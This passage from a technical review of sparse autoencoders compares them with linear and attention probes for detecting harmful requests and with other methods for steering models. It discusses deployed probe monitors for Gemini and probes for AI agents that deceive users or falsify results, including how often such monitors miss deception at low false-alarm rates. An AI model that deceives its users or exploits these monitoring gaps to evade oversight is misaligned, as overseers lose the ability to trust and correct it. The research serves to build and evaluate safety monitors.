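| Better of the two, by validation score | Better of last token and attention probe, by validation score | 8.7 |

Most of the apparent gain from max-pooling SAE latents therefore arose because the SAE probe read the whole text, while the probe it was compared with read only the end. The counts behind these percentages are small. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The remaining wins could be chance, or SAEs could really help on a few tasks.

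Gallifant and co-workers had reported a clearer advantage for SAE probes on safety-related tasks. Their SAE probes used pooling and all the latents, converted to on-off values, while their baseline read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off conversion with their own pooled probes and found that it made them worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the studies also differed in their choice of latents, classifiers and baselines.

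The best evidence for SAE probes on a commercial model comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used an SAE with about 512,000 latents on a version of GPT-4o. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat ordinary last-token probes when given enough training data. Sentiment was the exception when data were scarce, probably because the model had already summarised the review's sentiment by the last token, so pooling mostly added noise.

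Tillman and Mossing found that a method they call prompted probing worked even better on small datasets. They added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the activation at the end of the question. This requires extra computation for every text, but it lets the model gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probing also generalised well to non-English text and to a different conversation format. The SAE probes generalised worse than last-token probes in two of the four tests.

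They recommend SAE probes when there is no compute to spare for an extra prompt. However, they did not test an attention probe, which also needs no extra prompt and had removed most of the SAE advantage in the earlier study. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

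In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained and released Gemma Scope and put a lot of effort into SAEs, published a study of a single safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful user requests, including disguised ones, without flagging harmless requests that looked harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test. These test prompts came from different datasets and used disguises that were absent from the probes' training data.

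A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. The best single latent and small groups of latents did worse. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe and were almost perfect on familiar data, but they lost more accuracy on the OOD prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers suspected that Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, with none of the model's own replies. They continued training these SAEs on real chat conversations and trained others from scratch on such data. Both approaches helped, and the best single latent performed nearly as well as the linear probe in some cases, but neither approach eliminated the probe's advantage.

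They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It performed only 0.002 worse than a probe on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 worse on the OOD prompts (0.039 with the chat-tuned SAE). This probe could use every number in the reconstruction, so the drop came from information the SAE had discarded, not from limiting the probe to a few latents. That information hardly mattered on familiar prompts but was useful on new ones.

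It is unclear what else went wrong. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the linear probe could be combining many weaker signals that no small group of latents covers. Or it may represent harmful intent as one concept that the SAE failed to learn. The linear probe also scored nearly perfectly, so the SAE probes had almost no room to do better. The comparison favoured the linear probe in one respect, because the team had already used SAE latents to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data.

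The DeepMind study and the study of 113 datasets agree, but they are not independent. They share two authors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, and their main results both come from layer 20 of a Gemma-2-9B model, with SAEs from the same collection. The OpenAI results, from a different model and SAE, were somewhat more favourable to SAEs.

### Why DeepMind's team turned to other research

The team announced in the same update that it would give SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while. It called its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and gave several other reasons. Other researchers had found that SAEs did worse than baselines at steering models and at making them forget dangerous knowledge. The few clear successes against good baselines tended to be in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from using regular expressions (a notation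 for text patterns) in its code. The team also worried about known defects in SAEs, including absorption, missing concepts and latents that stay inactive on relevant text.

Smith and colleagues reasoned that no single failure was strong evidence against SAEs, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. This argument is stronger than any one of the experiments, though it depends on researchers having looked in the right places. The Anthropic researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better sparse probes. Smith and colleagues had also become unsure whether it would, and Kantamneni and colleagues list the same doubt among their limitations.

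The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained model behaviour, and said it might return to them if someone made progress on their main defects. It concluded that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs, because much of the investment depended on the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability.

### New combinations of known concepts

Linear probes did better in most of these comparisons, but they can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies familiar concepts in new combinations. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a probe can classify every combination in its training data perfectly and still fail on a new one.

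A small invented example shows how. Suppose a model represents three concepts in two dimensions, along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. A probe has to detect the first concept. In training, the first concept always appears with the second, and the third also appears only with the second. If each concept has strength 1 when present, the activations are

$$(1,0) + (0,1) = (1, 1) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,1) + (-1,-1) = (-1, 0)$$

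A probe that checks whether the first coordinate is positive gets both right. But when the first and third concepts appear together, the activation is $(1,0) + (-1,-1) = (0, -1)$. The first coordinate is now zero, so the probe misses the concept.

The activation still contains the information, because if concepts can only have positive strengths, the simplest way to build $(0, -1)$ from the three directions is to add the first and the third. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* favours sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation, whereas an SAE's encoder computes its answer in a single step. In the paper's toy experiment, even an SAE trained with the correct answers failed on the new combination, while sparse coding succeeded. This suggests that sparse dictionaries could work even though current SAEs have failed, but a toy model cannot show that sparse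 coding would beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests.

### Probes in deployed monitoring

Google now uses probes to watch for misuse of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a second language model over every conversation could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

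The comparison shows that the simplest linear probe was not good enough. It did not include an SAE probe, so it cannot show whether one would have done better. The table gives error rates for several classifiers. The overall figure is a weighted average over all test sets, with false alarms on ordinary requests penalized most heavily.

| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts (%) | Missed attacks, long prompts (%) | False alarms, ordinary short prompts (%) | Overall error (%) |
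|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 2.38 |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.3 | 2.04 |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all tokens, and a short harmful request has almost no effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Training on long prompts fixed the problem for the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Although trained only on shorter prompts, it still caught most attacks in long ones.

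The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The two can also be combined, with the probe handling clear cases and passing uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe passed 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. None of the methods was robust against determined attackers.

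These designs build on the attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced as a fairer baseline for SAEs. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, also traces several other recent monitoring methods back to this probe.

Deception is harder to detect than cyberattacks, because the text may look innocent and researchers have few clear examples to train on. Apollo Research tested SAE probes on deceptive behaviour in early 2025, and Smith and colleagues report that linear probes again did better. More recent work has moved towards more complex probes instead of SAEs. *Telling FIBS* cites evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently, or along many directions at once, so a probe that learns one kind may miss another.

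A probe with an excellent AUC can still be of limited use as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents that sometimes deceived their users while carrying out tasks with software tools. To detect falsification by a Gemini model, the researchers fed the records to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than Gemini's. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 percent of the records that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent.

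AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 neutral turns and 100 records with falsification. At the stricter threshold, this probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch about 19 of the falsified records. An SAE probe with a slightly lower AUC could in principle catch more with as few false alarms. Future comparisons of SAE probes and simpler ones should therefore also report how many cases each catches at a false-alarm rate low enough for real use.

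## Do SAE latents steer models better than simple methods?

An SAE latent might both flag a dangerous request and change the model's answer, whereas a probe only flags the request. The SAE's encoder detects the request, and its decoder supplies a direction that researchers can add to the activations. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration made steering the best-known use of SAEs. As Casper complained, Anthropic did not compare the latent with any other way of making a model talk about a bridge.

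### Two ways to push an activation

The simplest steering vector is a difference in means, or DiffMean. Researchers run the model on texts that contain a concept and on texts that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

They then add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model generates text. A larger multiple makes the concept more prominent, but too large a multiple produces nonsense.

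To steer with a latent, researchers often clamp it. They encode the activation $x$, set the latent's value $z_f$ to a chosen number $\alpha$, and decode the result. They then add back the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, because otherwise the SAE's mistakes would change the output even if nobody had touched a latent. The decoder only computes a weighted sum, so everything except the clamped latent cancels:

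$$\hat{x}_{\text{clamped}} + e = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of a fixed direction, but the multiple depends on how active the latent already was. If $\alpha$ is 50, a token where the latent is inactive gets 50 times $d_f$, and a token where its value is 20 gets 30 times $d_f$. Some researchers instead add the same multiple at every token. In both cases, the comparison with DiffMean mostly tests which direction steers better.

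### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison Casper had asked for. They tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a public website. Language models had written most of these descriptions, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Each concept therefore had a supposedly matching latent, which should have favored the SAEs.

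The methods that need training data got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, and generating a whole set cost about a cent. The detection task tested whether each method could recognise passages containing the concept, and some of the negative passages used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the researchers used each method to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary requests. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tried 14 strengths on five requests per concept and evaluated the best strength on five other requests.

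The baselines included two fine-tuning methods. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to detect a concept and steer towards it. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction to put before each request. The table gives averages over the four layers.

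| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

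The detection results reflect the quality of the descriptions more than the quality of the SAEs. When the researchers chose a latent using the training examples instead of the descriptions, the average AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words got 0.914, so the task didn't require much insight into the model.

Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents, which shows even more clearly that a direction can detect a concept without making the model express it.

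SAEs were not far behind DiffMean. With ties counted as half a win, DiffMean beat the SAE latent on 58.7 percent of concepts overall, but on only 52.2 percent at the later layer of the larger model. Prompting beat the SAE latent on 94.5 percent of concepts. The prompting score also rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE scores hardly changed.

The SAEs for the smaller model were at a disadvantage because they were trained on its base version, as none were available for the chat version. But the main results use the steering method that worked better for SAEs, adding the latent's direction, which scored 0.165, compared with 0.088 for clamping. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results are partly due to Neuronpedia's descriptions, which tend to be about individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

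### What the score rewards

GPT-4o mini also judged the responses. It gave each one a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how closely it related to the request ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, even for a response rated 2, 2 and 0, whose ordinary average is 1.33.

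Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from the same scoring system. They amplified a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and then warned about excessive drinking. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When they amplified a latent for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. This response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the request, so its overall score was 0.

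The score therefore rewards a model for bringing up an unrelated subject while still answering the question. This is a sensible way to measure control, but a poor way to check whether a latent's label is right. The answer about Beijing supports a connection between its latent and China at least as strongly as the answer about French supports one between the other latent and alcohol.

The scoring also suits prompting unusually well. GPT-4o mini was told to write prompts that make the model mention the concept even where it seems out of place, and the judge checks for such mentions. The rating for the request depends only on whether the response is on topic, so a wrong answer can get full marks. GPT-4o mini wrote both the steering prompts and the positive training examples, which might favor methods that use its text. That can't fully explain prompting's advantage, though, because DiffMean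 used the same examples and still steered badly.

The judge makes mistakes too. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a latent for ornithology, the model wrote that Walt Disney began life as a "mousey-looking bird", but the judge scored the response 0 for the concept. They also had Danish students rate some responses. The students gave some higher ratings than the judge did, but the small trial showed no clear bias for or against any steering method.

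### Latents that respond and latents that produce

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench got poor results partly because it steered with the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model produce it. For example, one latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was strongly active on the word "primary", but turning it up did not make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair in layer 22 worked much better, making the model write coherent text about a girl with messy hair.

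Their method starts with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most that are also among these 20. To compute its output score, the researchers turn the latent up strongly while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among possible next tokens:

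$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{k}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $k$ is that token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The full definition subtracts the same quantity computed without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral phrase. For a token near the top of the ranking, the score is almost equal to the token's probability. The calculation takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled examples.

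In a random sample of 100 latents per layer, high input scores were most common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Few latents scored high on both. This could explain why choosing the latent that best detects a concept did not improve steering in AxBench.

Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-9B towards the AxBench concepts, with and without a minimum output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
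|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the scores were already much higher in their rerun before they filtered out any latents. Compared with the rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

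Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they had sampled different requests or because the judge was unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged each rating over the five responses before taking the harmonic mean. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it can raise it a lot. For example, if one response is rated 2, 2 and 0 and another is rated 0, 2 and 2, each scores 0 separately, but averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.2. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting came straight from AxBench and were not raised in this way, so the comparison with them is unreliable.

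Filtering also removes concepts, so the filtered average covers only those whose latents passed, while the baselines were scored on all of them. In the random sample, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60 percent of latents. An engineer who wants to steer towards an excluded concept would need another latent or another method. A fairer comparison would score the baselines on the same filtered concepts, since these may be easier for every method.

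The output score itself seems useful. In a separate experiment on the random sample, the number of promoted tokens per generated text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4 as the threshold increased, while removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it. It reports that latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, possibly because of feature splitting. It suggests using these latents too.

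### Labels written by people

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that Neuronpedia's descriptions were a large part of the problem, so they looked for better labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with subjects such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it, and predicted a tag if that share passed a threshold. They then scored each pair of latent and tag by the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted posts that had the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that were predicted), corrected for how common the tag was. They discarded rare tags and latents with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs.

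Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents gave scores close to LoRA's on several forums, but below prompting's. On the concept rating alone, the gap between the latents and prompting mostly disappeared.

This result is much better for SAEs than AxBench's, but the comparison with LoRA has several problems. Using labels is fair, since LoRA and DiffMean also need labelled examples, though it gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, which was that they could supply steering directions for concepts nobody had labelled.

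Keeping the 50 best pairs is more of a problem. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the pairs before seeing how well each one steered, so they did not simply pick the successes. But because their procedure selects the concepts along with the latents, it tests SAEs only on concepts that have a well-matched latent. Users usually have a particular concept in mind and need a latent for it.

The comparison also used simpler concepts than AxBench did. Prompting did clearly better on the forum tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, and LoRA probably would have too. The comparison's biggest weakness is that it reused LoRA's score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts, so nobody knows whether LoRA would still be only slightly ahead.

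Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each pair. This cannot explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues had already chosen the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen state that AxBench used one value for all latents. Jørgensen and Hansen did have more data for choosing the strength, with 20 requests per pair instead of 10.

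Other parts of the study are more convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen developed the method on one layer and seven forums, then tested it on another layer and four other forums. They also found that dropping the output score, which checks a latent's effect on the output, made only a modest difference. Latents that matched a tag well usually steered towards it anyway. This differs from the result in AxBench, where better detectors steered no better. The reason may be that the forum tags are broad subjects, while many of Neuronpedia's descriptions are about particular words. However, Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different collection of SAEs.

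### Changing one fact and preserving another

AxBench tests whether a method can add a subject to a text. More precise control would change one fact in the model and leave related facts alone. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested whether SAE latents could be used to change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. It applied the RAVEL test, in which a trained mask selects the latents to replace, to four public SAEs, using 40 cities that GPT-2 small could locate correctly.

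The baseline was the same procedure with ordinary neurons. The upper limit was distributed alignment search, which learned directions for this particular task from labelled examples. An edit that does nothing scores about 50 percent.

Neurons scored about 70 percent. At layer 1, replacing the chosen neurons changed the country 96 percent of the time but preserved the continent only 46 percent. The best SAE, from OpenAI, also scored about 70 percent. The other three scored lower than neurons at every layer tested, and some fell below 50 percent. Distributed alignment search scored about 95 percent in the early layers, so a linear method can separate country from continent, but these SAEs had not learned to separate them.

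Some of the SAEs failed before anyone edited a latent. At layer 1, when Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the model's activation with the reconstruction from one of the SAEs, the model lost nearly all its information about where the cities were. With OpenAI's SAE, it kept 95 percent. The low scores therefore do not all reflect poorly separated concepts, and adding back the reconstruction error, as in clamping, avoids this loss. GPT-2 small is also a very weak model, and later SAEs may do better. But in Korznikov's tests on Gemma, a trained SAE only tied with a partly frozen one on causal editing, so a higher score would still need to be compared with a control.

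Researchers have also tried to use SAEs to remove knowledge, as in Farrell et al.'s *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). The general idea is to find latents for a dangerous subject and suppress them while the model runs. A successful method would stop the model from answering questions about making a pathogen, for example, but leave the rest of its knowledge of biology intact. The difficulty is the same as with cities and continents, but mistakes are more serious. Suppressing a latent also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention and get the knowledge back.

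### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. An SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, and steering pushes those activations to values the model would not normally produce. They call steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful than prompting in a product.

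This explains why prompting wins, but prompting is still a fair baseline for someone who wants to control a model. A company that wants its chatbot to mention a product cares about the quality and cost of the result, not how the method learned to produce it. However, AxBench omits the situation where steering might have an advantage, which is when users try to get a model to ignore its instructions. These attempts sometimes succeed against prompts, but users cannot remove a vector that the company adds to the model's activations. AxBench therefore cannot show which method resists such attempts better.

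Prompting is a much less relevant baseline when steering is meant to test an explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks that a latent represents baseball. A prompt that makes the model discuss baseball shows only that the model can follow instructions. The researcher should instead compare the latent, at the same strength, with other latents and with random directions, which AxBench's steering results don't include. The researcher could also show the steered texts to people who don't know the label and ask them to name the concept. A latent could do well on this test even if it scored 0 in AxBench, as the one for China did.

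Even then, a label could still be correct if steering failed. The latent for "primary" correctly detected the word, but steering with it made the model write "school". The label describes what activates the latent, while steering tests how the latent affects the output. Researchers need evidence about both before they can say what part the latent plays in the model.

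## Did the benchmarks test what safety researchers want interpretability for?

The probing and steering benchmarks measured how well SAEs detect or insert concepts that researchers chose beforehand. Some safety researchers accept the results but think the benchmarks tested the wrong thing. Much of this argument took place in an exchange on X, which Sam Marks copied into the comments below the DeepMind team's announcement that it was deprioritizing SAE research.

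### Who ran the negative studies?

The researchers who ran the main probing studies did not pick tasks on which SAEs were bound to lose. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that they could score objectively and that other people cared about, and among such tasks they chose one where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the study of 113 datasets, reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the team looked hard for a strong baseline. This was discouraging because the team's members "really wanted SAEs to win".

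The studies also had authors in common. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind's team worked with Kantamneni and colleagues, and their teammate Arthur Conmy co-wrote the 2024 study that tried to remove dangerous knowledge with SAEs. The AxBench steering study came from a group that was also presenting its own method.

People who hoped SAEs would do well had little reason to bias the tests against them. But because of the overlap, several negative results depend on one group's idea of a good test, which Marks disputes.

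### Could a perfect SAE fail a probing test?

Marks thinks sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary probes even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into latents that people can understand. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis isn't really about SAEs, or even about neural networks, since researchers could test it by having people label every concept in a set of messages and fitting a classifier to a few of the labels.

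A small calculation shows how a perfect dictionary could lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no single concept marks a request as harmful, but 100 independent concepts each hint at it. The strength of each concept has a standard deviation of 1 and is on average 0.3 higher in harmful requests. If a probe adds up $m$ of these concepts, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests is $0.3m$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m}$, so the two groups are

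$$d = \frac{0.3\,m}{\sqrt{m}} = 0.3\sqrt{m}$$

standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A dense probe that uses all 100 concepts has an AUC of 0.98. A sparse probe that uses only five has an AUC of 0.68, even though every latent it uses is exactly right.

A reader of the DeepMind post suggested that the model's own concept of harmful intent, which the reader called "schmarmful", might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly, but a probe built on it would make mistakes wherever the two differ. Smith and colleagues had labelled a request as harmful even if its disguise got the model to comply, so their labels recorded people's judgement of the request rather than the model's response to it. The reader proposed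 predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. This would better test whether latents describe the model, although an ordinary probe trained on past refusals would again be a strong baseline.

Marks was responding to Nanda, who had said earlier that people originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. Nanda thought finding unexpected concepts was still promising, and said his team had tested the other two. If SAEs did both, he would have expected them to do better on new kinds of prompts.

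Marks's objection doesn't apply to one of DeepMind's results, because it didn't involve a sparse probe. Even a dense probe did worse on new kinds of prompts when it was applied to the SAE's reconstructions, which wouldn't have happened if the SAE had captured everything. Marks may be right that a perfect SAE could fail the sparse-probing test, but this result shows that the SAE DeepMind tested was imperfect.

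Marks also clarified that he was criticising only experiments that use an SAE to limit a probe to a few latents. He considers a test fair if people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, but they had a language model judge only eight latents, so this was hardly a thorough test of Marks's proposal.

### How much should a failed task count?

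Nanda told Marks that his change of mind did not rest on one experiment, and repeated his team's argument that good uses for SAEs should not be so hard to find. He also argued that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

The size of the gap also troubled him. He would have been happy if SAE probes had done slightly worse than linear probes, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He acknowledged that this might be because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, as the calculation above shows, a gap would not be due to a flaw in the SAE.

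Part of the disagreement comes down to a single probability. Each failure multiplies the odds that SAEs decompose activations well by

$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{good SAE})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{poor SAE})}$$

Two people could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about SAEs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Both start at even odds that SAEs are good, and both think a poor SAE would fail a given task 90 percent of the time. The first thinks a good SAE would fail only 40 percent of the time, and so should multiply the odds by 0.44 after each failure. The second shares Marks's doubts and might think that even a good SAE would fail 80 percent of the time, which means multiplying the odds by 0.89. After four independent failures, the first person would be about 4 percent confident in SAEs and the second about 38 percent.

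This supports Nanda's argument to some extent, since even weak evidence adds up over enough tasks. But the calculation assumes the failures are independent. The actual studies shared authors and often SAEs, so their failures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

Marks also objected to treating linear probes as a rival interpretability method. He thinks a probe should count as a non-interpretability baseline if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine or use its direction. This makes the negative results worse for the field, because the probe's success then means that people need interpretability less than they thought. If the probe counted as an interpretability method, the same result would mean that interpretability works but SAEs are the wrong tool.

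Marks accepts this conclusion and applies it to results he had found encouraging. After ordinary text search did well in an experiment on finding a model's hidden goal, he became less confident that such tasks need interpretability at all. He mostly credited probes instead of SAEs when linear probes also found misleading patterns in a dataset, since people were arguably using those probes to understand something. Conmy wrote in the same exchange that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, and that SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

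### Concepts that researchers cannot name in advance

Tom McGrath, whose objection opened the exchange, was excited about unsupervised learning because he saw it as the only way to learn something new. The tasks on which SAEs lost did not require learning a new concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues generalize this point to explain the conflicting results. They argue that SAEs have lost on tasks where the concept is an input and done well on tasks where it is the output. The first group includes detecting mentions of basketball players and making a model more sycophantic. The second includes finding out what makes people click on a headline and what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

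Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

They suggest that SAEs do worse at detecting known concepts because they lose information. An SAE computes its latents from the activation alone, so the latents cannot contain anything about the text that is missing from the activation. In information theory, this follows from the data processing inequality. If $C$ is the concept, $x$ the activation and $z$ the latents, then

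$$I(C; z) \le I(C; x)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. The same is true of the reconstruction, which the SAE computes from the latents. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, some information about the activation is lost, and some of it may concern the concept. The best possible classifier on the latents can therefore never beat the best possible classifier on the activation, and may be worse.

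But this limit applies to the best possible classifiers, not to the ones researchers train. Suppose an activation is a single number, which is 2 or −2 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear probe cannot score both 2 and −2 higher than it scores 0. An SAE with one latent that is active above 1 and another that is active below −1 makes the problem easy, because the concept is present whenever either latent is active. The latents contain no more information than the original number, but they put it in a form that a simple probe can use. The encoder's threshold makes such latents possible, which one commenter on the DeepMind post overlooked in arguing that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can.

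Researchers hoped that SAE latents would make the relevant information easier for probes to use, especially with little data. The information-loss argument doesn't rule this out, so it doesn't by itself explain why SAE probes did worse. DeepMind's test on reconstructions is better evidence because it shows that the SAE had discarded information that helped on new prompts.

Peng and colleagues' stronger argument is that a flawed SAE can still be useful for discovery, because researchers can test the resulting hypotheses without the SAE. A latent that is inactive on half of all surprising headlines would be a poor detector of surprise, but it can still lead researchers to the right hypothesis.

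Some of the people behind the negative results now agree with much of this. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model. But he said they do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know roughly which concept they want to detect or manipulate. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much discovery matters and whether SAEs are better at it than other methods. One commenter on the DeepMind post compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but often divide it in strange ways. The commenter thought it unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to the model's activations, or methods that don't need expensive training beforehand.

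The distinction also fits the existing results better than it predicts new ones. Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may also do well on known concepts, and they cite positive results, including one on removing concepts from image generators. They can therefore welcome successes on known concepts without counting failures against their position. They also acknowledge that someone might think the most important problems involve known concepts.

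Many safety problems are hard to classify in this way. An auditor who worries that a model is deceiving its users can name the concept, but may have no reliable examples of it for training a probe.

### When no data isolate the problem

In his exchange with the DeepMind team, Marks estimated that only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the value lies in overseeing a model's cognition when researchers have no data that isolate the part they are worried about.

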